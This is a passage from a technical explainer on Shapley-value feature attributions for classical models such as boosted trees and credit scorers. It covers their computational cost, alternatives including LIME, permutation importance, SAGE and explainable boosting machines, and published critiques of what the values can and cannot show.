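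Operation counts also exaggerate some differences between algorithms. By operation count, quadrature should be about 2.3 times faster than TreeSHAP for the 64-leaf tree, but the two were almost equally fast on Wettenstein and colleagues' small house-price model, which has trees of this size.

The fixed overhead of a single request is especially noticeable on a GPU. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which presents another quadrature method, reports the time to explain one row of a single 256-leaf tree. Its program took 0.41 milliseconds, Quadrature-TreeSHAP 1.33 and GPUTreeSHAP 2.41. Wettenstein and colleagues' GPU program explained 1,000 rows of their small house-price model in about one millisecond. GPUs are therefore best suited to explaining whole tables. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) reports speedups of up to 19 times for attributions and up to 340 times for interaction values,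 compared with 40 CPU cores.

### When a high ratio is acceptable

Whether a ratio is acceptable depends on how long the prediction takes and how many explanations the user needs. A loan officer who reads one explanation would not notice the difference between 0.3 and 3 milliseconds. Even the forest's 0.13 seconds is short compared with the time it takes to read the explanation.

Explaining every decision in a large stream is more demanding. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European bank's XGBoost model that checks about 4.2 million card payments a day using 87 features. The system has 200 milliseconds per payment to prepare the features, make the prediction and explain it. We can estimate the computing time from Tolay's results, although the bank's model and hardware would differ. At 294 microseconds each, 4.2 million explanations would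 take about 21 minutes. Explaining one day's payments with Tolay's forest would take almost seven days, so the bank would need at least seven computers like Tolay's to keep up.

KernelSHAP would also use almost all the time allowed for each payment. With 87 features and 100 background rows, the SHAP library's default setting requires 222,200 predictions, which take 0.18 seconds even at XGBoost's batch speed of 0.82 microseconds each.

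*A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026) argues that computing Shapley values for every transaction is too slow when a payment decision must take less than 50 milliseconds, because the number of coalitions grows exponentially. This concern is reasonable for neural networks, but much less so for boosted trees. Computing the explanation for a single row took only 3.3 milliseconds with Tolay's XGBoost model. The bank can also compute the explanation after the payment decision if the decision does not depend on it.

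If a model is slow to predict, its explanations can take too long even when the ratio of explanation time to prediction time is moderate. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) reports 7.5 milliseconds for a neural network's prediction and 6.21 seconds for its SHAP explanation. That ratio, 828, is much lower than the one for Tolay's forest in batches, but 6.21 seconds is far too slow for a live payment.

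For research projects, the total computing time can be the problem instead. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports that SHAP explanations took 27.6 days on an 80-core server, at an average of 30 to 90 seconds each. The experiments covered only 100 test rows per model, plus six altered versions of each row. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of CPU time for their kidney disease data, and more than three years for the interaction values.

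### Smaller samples and fewer explanations

The easiest way to reduce KernelSHAP's computation is to use less background data. For larger problems, the SHAP library's documentation suggests using a single reference row or a summary made with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar rows and represents each group by its average. For 20 features, using ten averages reduces the number of predictions from 208,800 to 20,880, and using a single row reduces it to 2,088. But the background data are part of the value function, so changing them also changes the attributions being estimated.

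MathWorks timed Shapley explanations of a neural network that predicts property prices in New York. One explanation took 138 seconds with all 91,446 rows as background data, and 1.7 seconds with 500 rows, at most 32 coalitions and eight parallel processes. The model has nine features and therefore 512 possible coalitions, so the number of predictions fell by a factor of up to about 2,900, while the time fell by a factor of 81. Fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time as the calculation shrinks. MathWorks does not report how much the attributions changed.

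Another option is to explain only some of the decisions. Tolay compared several rules for choosing them, using a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless connections. Explaining only predicted attacks avoided about 51% of the explanations but left out every attack the model had missed. Explaining only uncertain predictions, with an attack probability between 40% and 60%, avoided more than 99.5% of the explanations but covered almost none of the real attacks, because the models were usually confident, even about many of the attacks they missed.

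Tolay's preferred rule is to explain every predicted attack and any other connection whose attack probability exceeds a low threshold. For XGBoost, a threshold of 0.65% covered about 95% of the missed attacks and avoided 23% of the explanations. Lowering the coverage to 90% avoided 32%.

The saving depends a lot on how common the important cases are. On Tolay's original test data, where about 95% of connections were attacks, the same 95% rule avoided only 2.6% of the explanations. Fraud is much rarer at the European bank, which confirms only about 0.08% of its payments as fraudulent, so it could explain only the payments it blocks or sends to an analyst. If it flagged 1% of payments, explaining them would take only about 1.6 hours of computing a day, even with a model as slow as Tolay's forest.

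### Training a network to output the values

Sampling methods start again for every row, even if they have just explained a very similar one. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a second neural network that returns all of a row's Shapley values in one model call. This is called amortisation, because it spreads a large initial computation over many later explanations.

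Training does not require a set of correct Shapley values to imitate. FastSHAP uses KernelSHAP's regression, but adjusts the weights $\theta$ of one network for all rows instead of solving a separate problem for each. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $v_x$ is the value function for row $x$, and $\phi_i(x;\theta)$ is the network's attribution for feature $i$. Each training step has four parts:

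1. Draw a row from the data and a coalition with KernelSHAP's probabilities.
2. Run the network on the row to get an attribution for each feature.
3. Divide any difference between their sum and the required total equally among the features.
4. Compare the attributions of the features in the coalition with the change in the model's output, and adjust the network to reduce the squared error.

For the loan applicant in the first section, the network might output 20 points for income, 22 for debt and 0 for account age. These add up to 42 instead of 45, so the third step adds one point to each. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction always brings the attributions as a whole closer to the true values. Here the sum of squared errors falls from 21.5 to 18.5, even though the attribution for income becomes less accurate.

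With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimizing the training objective gives the exact Shapley values, but in practice the network only approximates them. Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP by explaining neural networks and boosted trees on four tables with 12 to 96 features. On three of the tables, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per row to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Paired sampling reduced this to between 250 and 1,000, and pairing each random order with its reverse reduced it to between 200 and 500. The comparison predates the more accurate estimators described in the previous section, which might need fewer evaluations.

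These errors are averages, so the explanation for a particular applicant may still be inaccurate. The network is more likely to be wrong about applicants unlike those in its training data, and its explanation can be wrong even when the values add up to the correct total.

A later method, *Stochastic Amortization* (2024), trains the network on rough sampling estimates of the Shapley values. If these estimates are correct on average, their random errors tend to cancel out over many training examples. On images, the method was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples.

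Training pays off only after enough explanations. The break-even point is

$$n = \frac{\text{training time}}{\text{time per explanation without the network} - \text{time per explanation with it}}$$

Jethani and colleagues trained FastSHAP on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, in 694 minutes. Explaining 1,000 images then took 0.04 minutes, compared with 454 for KernelSHAP, so FastSHAP takes less total time, including training, after about 1,530 images. On Imagenette, a smaller set of larger pictures, training took 146 minutes and KernelSHAP took 1,090 minutes per 1,000 images, so FastSHAP takes less total time after about 135 images.

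The break-even point is higher when the alternative is faster. DeepSHAP, an approximation designed for neural networks, explained 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 5.4 minutes, so FastSHAP would have to explain about 130,000 images to make up for its training time. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports a similar spread for a trained explainer that ranks parts of an image by importance. After about 4.5 hours of training on four GPUs, the explainer broke even at 1,190 to 19,190 explanations, depending on the method it replaced.

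An explainer is rarely worth training for boosted trees. One hour of training takes as long as computing about 12 million exact explanations of Tolay's XGBoost model, at 294 microseconds each, or about 26,000 of the slower forest. The bank would also have to retrain the explainer whenever it replaced the model, so the explainer would need to save enough time before then to make up for its training.

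## Other importance scores for classical models

Many other scores take less computation than Shapley values. They also measure different things, so a feature can rank first on one score and last on another even when both are calculated correctly. In the table, $N$ is the number of rows, $M$ the number of features, $R$ the number of times the analyst shuffles each column, and $G$ the number of values tried for a feature.

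| Score | What goes in | Question it answers | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | A linear model's weights | How much does the output change when the feature rises by one unit? | None |
| Split-based importance | The trees' training record | How much did tests on this feature improve the fit to the training data? | None |
| Permutation importance | Rows with known outcomes | How much worse are the predictions after shuffling this column? | $N(1+MR)$ |
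| Partial dependence | Rows of data | What would the average prediction be if every row had this value? | $GN$ per feature |
| LIME | One row and a summary of the data | Which simple formula imitates the model near this row? | Often 5,000 per row |
| Counterfactual explanation | One row and a desired outcome | What is the smallest change that would produce this outcome? | Depends on the search |

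### Coefficients and splits

The linear credit model above predicts a risk of 30 minus 0.4 times income plus 0.5 times debt, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. These coefficients describe the model completely, but their sizes rank the features poorly because they depend on the units. Measuring income in dollars would change its coefficient to −0.0004 without changing any prediction. Analysts can correct for this by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation. Correlation is harder to correct for, because when two columns are nearly identical, training can give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one with little effect on the predictions.

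Trees have no coefficients, but each test splits a group of training rows into two groups that are usually purer. A common measure is the Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of borrowers in the group who defaulted. It is 0.5 for an evenly mixed group and 0 for a pure one. Gini importance adds up the reductions in impurity from all the tests on a feature, weighting each reduction by the number of rows that reached the test. A cruder score counts the tests on the feature.

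Both scores favour features with many values. Take four borrowers, two of whom defaulted, and two random columns: a yes-or-no column that divides the borrowers into pairs, and an account number that is different for everyone. The yes-or-no column allows only one split. It has a one-in-three chance of separating the defaulters perfectly, which reduces the impurity by 0.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the average reduction is 0.17. The account number allows three splits, and the training algorithm picks the best. The chance of a perfect split is the same, but when there isn't one, the algorithm can still isolate a single borrower, which reduces the impurity by 0.17. The average reduction is therefore 0.28, although neither column helps to predict anything about new borrowers.

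### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Permutation importance avoids this bias if the analyst uses rows that the model did not train on. The analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one column so that each row receives another row's value, and measures the error again. The increase in error is the feature's importance. A column of noise scores close to zero, because on new data its real values are no more useful than shuffled ones. With 10,000 rows, 20 features and five shuffles per column, the calculation requires about a million predictions, which take less than a second at the batch speed of Tolay's XGBoost model.

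The score can be misleading when features are correlated. If a model uses both income and savings, shuffling income leaves much of the same information in the savings column, so each can look unimportant even if the two together matter a lot. Shuffling also creates the same kind of impossible rows as the interventional definition. Retraining the model with one feature removed at a time avoids the impossible rows but not the problem with correlated features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* that two perfectly correlated features would both appear unimportant, because the retrained model can use whichever one remains.

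Partial dependence gives a curve instead of a single number. For feature $j$ and a value $a$, it is

$$\text{PD}_j(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\bigl(a,\, x^{(k)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

where $x^{(k)}_{-j}$ holds the other features of row $k$. The curve can show, for example, that risk falls with income up to a certain level and then stays flat. Each point on it is the interventional value function for a coalition with one member. No larger coalition enters the calculation, so the curve can hide interactions. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is true, and each is true half of the time. Both curves are flat at 0.5, even though the two features completely determine the output.

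### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains one prediction by imitating the model nearby. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Create many altered versions $z$ of the row $x$.
2. Run the model on each version.
3. Give each version a weight that falls with its distance from $x$.
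4. Fit a linear model $g$ to the outputs, using no more than a chosen number of features.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\bigl[f(z) - g(z')\bigr]^2$$

Here $D$ is the distance, $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood, and $z'$ is a simplified description of $z$, such as a list of ones and zeros marking which words remain in a text. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. With 5,000 altered versions, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from an image network took about ten minutes.

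KernelSHAP solves a regression of the same form, with weights that lead to the Shapley values. LIME has no such rule for choosing $\sigma$, and the choice can reverse the explanation. Imagine an applicant who earns $40,000, and a model that gives these risks at nearby incomes:

| Income | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 24% | 19% | 20% | 21% | 16% |

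If $\sigma$ is $10,000, the three middle points dominate the regression, and each extra $10,000 appears to raise the risk by 0.5 points. If $\sigma$ is $20,000, the outer points count for more, and each extra $10,000 appears to lower the risk by 1 point. Both lines fit their own neighbourhoods, but a reader who sees only one coefficient can't tell that the other value of $\sigma$ gives the opposite sign.

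Christoph Molnar writes in his textbook chapter *LIME* that the Python package's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and that nobody has a good method for finding a better one. Molnar also found that repeating the random sampling can change the explanation, and recommends using LIME on tables only with great care.

By default, the LIME package sorts each column into four bins and records only whether an altered row falls into the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove that any two rows in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The model's predictions for those rows can differ, so LIME's coefficients cannot always add up to the prediction as Shapley values do. Two nearly identical rows on opposite sides of a bin boundary can also get very different explanations.

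The same analysis shows how the coefficients depend on the width. As the width shrinks, they all go to zero. As it grows, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

$$\tfrac43\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_j \text{ in the same bin as } x_j] - \mathbb{E}[f(z)]\bigr)$$

which is roughly what the feature adds to the empty coalition. Between the two extremes, a coefficient can change sign, as one did in Garreau and von Luxburg's test on a model of wine quality. They consider the default width large enough to avoid the worst of this. They also prove that LIME gives zero to features that the model does not use, and coefficients proportional to the true ones when the model is linear.

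### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant may care less about why the model gave a certain score than about how to get a different one. A counterfactual explanation is the closest row $x'$ that would lead to the desired decision:

$$\min_{x'} D(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \le t$$

where $t$ is the highest risk that the bank accepts. The linear credit model gives an applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $40,000 a risk of 38%. If the bank's limit is 30%, the applicant could qualify by paying off $16,000 of debt or by earning $20,000 more. The Shapley values for the same applicant, 10 points for debt and 8 for income, measure the difference from an average applicant and contain no such targets.

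For a linear model, simple algebra gives the smallest change. For other models, a program usually has to search through altered rows, and the number of model calls depends on the search. The result depends on how the distance $D$ compares a dollar of debt with a dollar of income or a year of age. Many changes may be about equally small, and some may be impossible, such as becoming younger. Even a feasible change guarantees only a different output from the model, not that the applicant will become more likely to repay.

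### Two ways to rank features with Shapley values

The usual way to turn Shapley values into a global score is to explain many rows and average the absolute value of each feature's attributions. The average measures how far the feature typically moves the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, divides the model's accuracy instead. Covert and colleagues define its value function as the reduction in average error when the model knows the features in $S$:

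$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction, $f_S$ is the model's average output given the features in $S$, and $f_\varnothing$ is its overall average. The SAGE values are the Shapley values of this function.

The two scores can rank features differently. Suppose a model uses two independent facts about a customer, each true for half of the customers, to predict how many days late a payment will be. The average delay is 10 days. Low savings add 3 days to this average and adequate savings subtract 3, and the model has learned this effect correctly. A recent move adds 2 days and no recent move subtracts 2, but the model overestimates this effect, adding or subtracting 4 days instead.

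| Features present | Mean squared error | Reduction, $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2^2 + 3^2 = 13$ | 0 |
| Recent move | $2^2 + 3^2 = 13$ | 0 |
| Savings | $2^2 = 4$ | 9 |
| Both | $2^2 = 4$ | 9 |

The mean absolute Shapley value is 4 for the recent move and 3 for savings, so the move ranks first. The move's SAGE value is 0, compared with 9 for savings, because adding the fact about the move only changes the model's error from 2 days in one direction to 2 days in the other.

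The mean absolute Shapley value is therefore the better choice for learning what drives a model's predictions, and it requires no known outcomes. SAGE is better for finding which columns make the model accurate, and it can reveal faulty data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month column in a bank's marketing data by one, the column's SAGE value fell sharply. Calculating SAGE directly took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than explaining the error on each row and averaging the results.

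SAGE's advantage over scores that need less computation is less clear. Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and measured how well each subset's total importance correlated with the new model's performance. On the marketing data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance. On the other four datasets, the two methods' correlations were also within 0.003 of each other.

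Correlated features raise the same problem as before. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE, as defined, can credit features that the model never uses. In practice, programs often use the interventional definition of absence instead. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents software for R, calls this version marginal SAGE. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also warns against using any global Shapley score as a rule for choosing which columns to keep. For example, two identical columns can share the credit equally even though the model needs only one.

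### How often explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They compared the top features, their order and their signs rather than the raw scores, because different methods use different scales.

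The study then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in the input. It used data on criminal defendants (seven features), loan applicants (20 features), news articles and photographs. For a neural network that assessed the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Sampling error in KernelSHAP cannot explain this, because with seven features the researchers could evaluate all 128 coalitions. The methods generally disagreed more about the loan applicants.

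The methods disagreed even more on the news articles. Among the 11 most important words, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. Two random rankings of a typical 44-word text would match at a given position about 2% of the time. For photographs divided into regions, however, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top features.

For the defendants, the study compared each method's top five features out of seven. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so high agreement on this measure means little.

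Disagreement also doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. If an applicant's debt is exactly average, its Shapley value in the linear credit model is zero, while its gradient is still 0.5. The Shapley value measures the difference from an average applicant, and the gradient measures the effect of borrowing more. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes LIME as a combination of three choices: a type of simple model, a way of altering the input and a measure of error. Methods that differ in any of these can give different answers even with unlimited computation.

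In practice, users often don't know which answer they need. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same defendant, choosing defendants for whom the two rankings were as similar as possible. In 68% of responses, participants still said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to choose between conflicting explanations, they often cited a method's theory or recent publication, or picked whichever matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had faced such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them.

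### Models that are their own explanation

An analyst can avoid choosing among explanation methods by training a model that people can read directly. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as open-source software, has the form

$$g\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y]\bigr) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

For yes-or-no outcomes, $g$ converts a probability into log-odds. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, and the model can add terms $f_{ij}$ for selected pairs of features. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023) describes a training algorithm that fits small trees to one feature at a time and cycles through all the features, taking such small steps that the order of the features does not matter. Each feature's curve is the sum of its trees.

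To make a prediction, the program looks up one number per term and adds them. Those numbers are also the explanation, so explaining the prediction takes almost no extra computation. If the model has no pair terms, the interventional Shapley value of a feature is $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$, which is the feature's number minus its average. The reader can also see the whole curve for a feature such as income, which shows how its contribution would change if the income were different.

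Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that reproduced the original model perfectly would make that model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

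Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history. She also reports that a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks make mistakes in 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.

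*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove no readable model is similarly accurate.

Rudin's argument about imperfect copies applies most directly to LIME and to ProPublica's linear model. TreeSHAP does not copy the model, and its values are exact for the chosen definition of an absent feature. They can still leave out what a user needs to know, which is another of her objections to explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues had already argued for explaining any model, because many of the most accurate models are not readable and even a linear model is hard to understand if hundreds of features contribute to a prediction. An auditor who has to examine a company's existing model also cannot replace it with a simpler one. Rudin's rule sets a very high standard of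 proof as well, because failing to find an accurate readable model does not show that none exists.

Readable models often give up very little accuracy on tabular data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared models on 40 datasets by their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EBMs averaged 0.919, and LightGBM and XGBoost both averaged 0.917. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM led with 0.909, while EBMs and XGBoost both scored about 0.908.

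*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found a similar result on one health task. The EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, and TabICL, a large neural network already trained on other tables, scored 0.8440. The EBM made predictions for 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a GPU.

A model that matches XGBoost may still fall short of the best available model. *TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark that rates models by how often they beat one another. After several versions of each model were tuned and combined, RealMLP, a neural network, scored 1,569 points and XGBoost scored 1,446. On the usual scale for such ratings, RealMLP would win about two out of three comparisons with XGBoost. Averages are also a poor guide to results on a particular table, so a bank that wants to follow Rudin's advice can train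 an EBM alongside its boosted trees and measure the difference on its own applicants.

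## What Shapley explanations of classical models can and cannot show

People who read Shapley values often want to know something the values do not directly measure, such as why the bank refused a loan or how the applicant could get one, so even exact values can mislead them.

### Using, causing and changing

Suppose a credit model predicts an applicant's risk of default, and the fact that she rents her home has a Shapley value of 6 points. A reader could take this number as support for three different claims:

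| Claim | Meaning in this example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the feature | Changing the housing column changes some predictions | The model |
| The feature causes the outcome | Renting makes people more likely to default | An experiment or causal knowledge about borrowers |
| The person can change the result | She would get the loan if she bought a home | New predictions for altered rows, and knowledge of what she can alter |

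An interventional Shapley value is direct evidence only for the first claim. A feature the model ignores is a null player and gets zero, so an exact value of 6 points proves that the model depends on the housing column. But a value of zero does not prove that the model ignores a feature, as we saw with average debt in the linear credit model.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) points to an example of this mistake in medical research. A team studying eligibility rules for cancer trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

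The second claim fails if renting is only a sign of low savings. The model can then predict well from the housing column even though buying a home would not make anyone more likely to repay. The third claim can fail even when the first two are true, because the applicant may be unable to buy a home, or the purchase may leave her with more debt.

A dishonest developer can also hide which features a model uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real rows but behaved differently on the mixed rows that KernelSHAP creates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair. An auditor therefore cannot clear a model of discrimination just because a protected feature has a small attribution.

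### Fair shares and human questions

Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value, even if it is a fair division, is often the wrong kind of answer. For example, a model might multiply two independent features, each with an average of zero. For a row with the values 2 and 50, the output is 100. Knowing only one of the values leaves the expected output at zero, so the Shapley value splits the 100 equally between the two features. But raising the first feature by one unit adds 50 to the output, while raising the second by one adds only 2.

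The equal split is defensible, since neither value produces anything without the other. Shapley interaction values make this dependence visible, because both main effects are zero and the whole output is an interaction. A reader can't see this from the two attributions alone.

Another of their arguments comes from social science. When people ask for an explanation, they usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The interventional definition compares a prediction with the average prediction, which the model may not give to anyone. For example, if a model gives every applicant a risk of either 5% or 65% and the average is 20%, no applicant has the average risk.

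A better reference row can solve that problem, but the attribution still averages several comparisons. In the first loan example, income adds either 10 or 25 points to a coalition, and its Shapley value of 17.5 is the average of the two. Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging every possible comparison gives a sensible summary, because people find some comparisons much more meaningful than others.

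They illustrate this with a beetle whose wings grow long at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people tend to name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues consider this at odds with dividing the credit among all three factors. The conflict is milder than it sounds, because Shapley values also rank the temperature highest when the baseline is the absence of all three. The temperature completes the combination needed for long wings in four of the six orders in which the factors can be added, and each mutation does so in one. The temperature therefore gets two-thirds of the credit and each mutation one-sixth, whereas a person would leave the mutations out.

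Shapley attributions also depend on the choice of features. Under the conditional definition, adding an exact copy of one column can change the attributions of the other columns, even if the prediction for every real row stays the same. Two honest auditors can therefore report different attributions for what is effectively the same model.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance and recommend methods designed for specific uses. Their objections are weakest for a linear model with independent features, where each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its mean.

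### Predicting the effect of a change

Applicants often want to know what would happen if one of their features were different. Kumar and colleagues show how an attribution can mislead them with a model that has one feature,

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$$

where $x$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. This person has an above-average $x$ and a large positive attribution, and might expect a higher $x$ to raise the score further. But 2 is the highest score the model can give, so any change would lower it.

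Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem extends to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency property. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties.

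An invented pair of credit models shows how the argument works. Both models use only income, and the applicants are spread equally over five levels:

| Income | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model A | 36% | 33% | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Risk in model B | 36% | 20% | 30% | 33% | 6% |

In both models, the average risk is 25% and an applicant who earns $40,000 has a risk of 30%, so completeness requires an attribution of 5 points to income. Yet earning another $10,000 lowers the risk by 10 points in model A and raises it by 3 in model B. The attribution does not show which model the bank is using.

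The proof does the same for any two kinds of behaviour near the applicant. It keeps the nearby predictions as they are and adjusts the more distant ones until the average produces the desired attribution. Suppose a user has a rule that looks only at the attributions and decides whether the risk rises or falls with income. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the rule's chance of being right on the rising model that suits it worst, and $p_{\text{fall}}$ its chance on the worst falling model. Then

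$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives one-half for each, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that some of the background data lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with sloping lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not. Trees produce steps instead of sloping lines, so the theorem does not cover them as stated. The problem still affects trees, because models A and B could both be small decision trees.

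One reply is that the result is unsurprising. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) summarises it as showing that a linear model cannot capture a highly non-linear one. The paper claims a more troubling result, that attributions fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. To address this, it proposes assigning attributions to groups of features.

The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and training a bank's model may rarely produce anything like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of five tables, including one of credit applications, and three image collections. They explained 20 examples per network, then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect with what the feature's attribution suggested. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all tests. LIME and two gradient-based methods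 sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method beat guessing on images.

These results are strong evidence against using SHAP to predict how small input changes affect a neural network's output. The experiments did not include tree ensembles, and SHAP might do better on a boosted model whose predicted risk falls steadily with income.

Users can change a feature and run the model again to see how the output responds, so they do not have to rely on the attributions for this. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough if the output cannot change faster than a known rate. In their example, a program checks whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 predictions, it has a better than 90% chance of detecting such a change, with no false alarms. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance after five predictions.

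Classical models make this approach easy. At its batch speed, Tolay's XGBoost model makes 20,000 predictions in about 16 milliseconds. The guarantee does not apply to tree ensembles, because their predictions jump at thresholds. But a program can check one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, which is better than the guarantee because it gives the exact effect of every possible change to one feature while the others stay fixed.

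### Irrelevant features with high scores

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva base their objection on logic. They call a set of features sufficient if keeping those features at their current values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed from it. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones.

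Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a small example with two yes-or-no features. Rescaled and presented as a credit model, it predicts these risks:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | 10% | 50% |
| Guarantor | 40% | 40% |

All four combinations are equally common, and the applicant has a guarantor and high debt. The average risk is 35%. It is 40% for people with a guarantor, 45% for people with high debt and 40% for people with both. The Shapley values are

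$$\phi_{\text{guarantor}} = \tfrac12(40-35) + \tfrac12(40-45) = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac12(45-35) + \tfrac12(40-40) = 5$$

Having a guarantor fixes the risk at 40%, so debt is irrelevant to this prediction. A decision tree that tests for a guarantor first would reach it without testing debt. Yet the Shapley explanation assigns all 5 points to debt and none to the guarantor.

The axioms hold in this example. The Shapley values account for the difference between this applicant's 40% and the average of 35%, and that average includes people without guarantors, for whom debt matters. Knowing about the guarantor raises the expected risk when debt is unknown and lowers it by the same amount when debt is known, so the two effects cancel. The values correctly describe how the applicant compares with the average, but they would mislead someone who wants to know which fact determined the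 prediction.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist among functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, for every even number of features from four upwards. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. Both are existence proofs, so it is still unclear how often trained models behave this way.

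Critics could also object that the examples are artificial. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) respond with a model whose inputs and outputs vary continuously, but they designed this model, too, to make Shapley explanations fail. Researchers outside the group have taken the problem seriously. For example, *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which applies Shapley values to database queries, accepts that the work casts doubt on SHAP's theoretical guarantees.

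Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function, not the Shapley formula, and propose replacing it with

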